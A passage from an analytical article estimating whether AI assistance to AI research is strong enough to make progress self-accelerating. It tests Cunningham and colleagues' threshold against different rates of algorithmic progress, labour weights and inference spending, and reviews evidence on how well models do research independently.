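4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or a gain of 9%. That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough. With these values its strength is about 0.56. By the formula given earlier, a loop of this strength would make progress 2.3 times as fast while outside inputs kept growing, so the conclusion is compatible with METR's later finding of a doubled pace.

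#### A different rate of algorithmic progress

The result is sensitive to the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold yearly progress but don't use it in their calibration, so the following calculation is not theirs. If efficiency rises tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7% per point. The 9% gain is above this threshold, which reverses the result.

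| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per index point | Loop strength with a fourfold uplift | Loop strength with a twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6× | 9.4% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10× | 7.3% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 20× | 5.6% | 1.54 | 0.77 |

With a fourfold uplift, whether the loop reaches the threshold depends on whether yearly progress is above or below roughly sevenfold, which is well within the range of published estimates. With a twofold uplift, the top of the range in METR's survey, the loop stays below the threshold in every row.

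Research effort may also have grown more than threefold while algorithms improved tenfold. If it grew fivefold, the threshold would be about 11%, and the loop would again be too weak.

#### Labour is only part of research effort

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic staff's own reports, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. It also covers only labour, whereas the condition refers to all research effort, including experiments. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles research effort, a gain of 4.4% per point. If it has a third of the weight, the gain is 2.9%. In both cases the loop is below the threshold even with tenfold algorithmic progress.

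There are also reasons to think the loop is stronger than this. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and models probably contributed much more to research late in that period than early on. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last eight points, each of them raised the uplift by 19%, or 9% if labour gets half the weight. With tenfold algorithmic progress, that would be enough for acceleration. The staff's reports of a twelvefold uplift by autumn also suggest a rapid recent rise, although they have the same weaknesses as the fourfold figure.

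METR's pilot could eventually provide a better estimate. A 1.8-fold speed-up between two models would meet the 15% threshold if the models were less than about four index points apart. This assumes that other research sped up as much as this one task and that experiments didn't slow that research down.

#### An estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate ε(R,C) without asking anyone about productivity. A better model is useful partly because it can replace a larger number of weaker ones. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one extra index point is equivalent to 15–30% more inference compute. Multiplying this percentage by inference compute's share of research spending gives the effect of one point on total research effort.

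If inference compute made up a tenth of spending, each point would add only 1.5–3%. Reaching the 15% threshold would take about half of the budget at the upper estimate and slightly more than all of it at the lower one. With tenfold algorithmic progress, a share between a quarter and a half would be enough. No company has published its share. It was probably small until coding agents became common, but it can change quickly, since OpenAI has increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding a hundredfold. The 15–30% estimate dates from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks, so it may not describe current models well.

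### What AI systems can do on their own

AI can help human researchers a great deal and still be unable to continue the research without them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to.

Studies of AI doing research independently have so far given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research rate highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

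Four attempts are a small sample, but weak research taste would fit the results of the NanoGPT contest, where agents easily found small improvements but people found the large ones.

Participants in METR's pilot with Fable 5 had a clear target, a way to measure progress towards it, and their own judgement about what to try, so the pilot didn't test independent research.

The reports that companies publish with their models also contain mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people do in 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with its researchers' decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However,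 choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project, because a person has already chosen the problem and brought the work to that point.

A more direct test would be to ask a model to match a discovery that people have already made. The discovery would have to be missing from the model's training data, so the test would stop being fair once models had learned about it.
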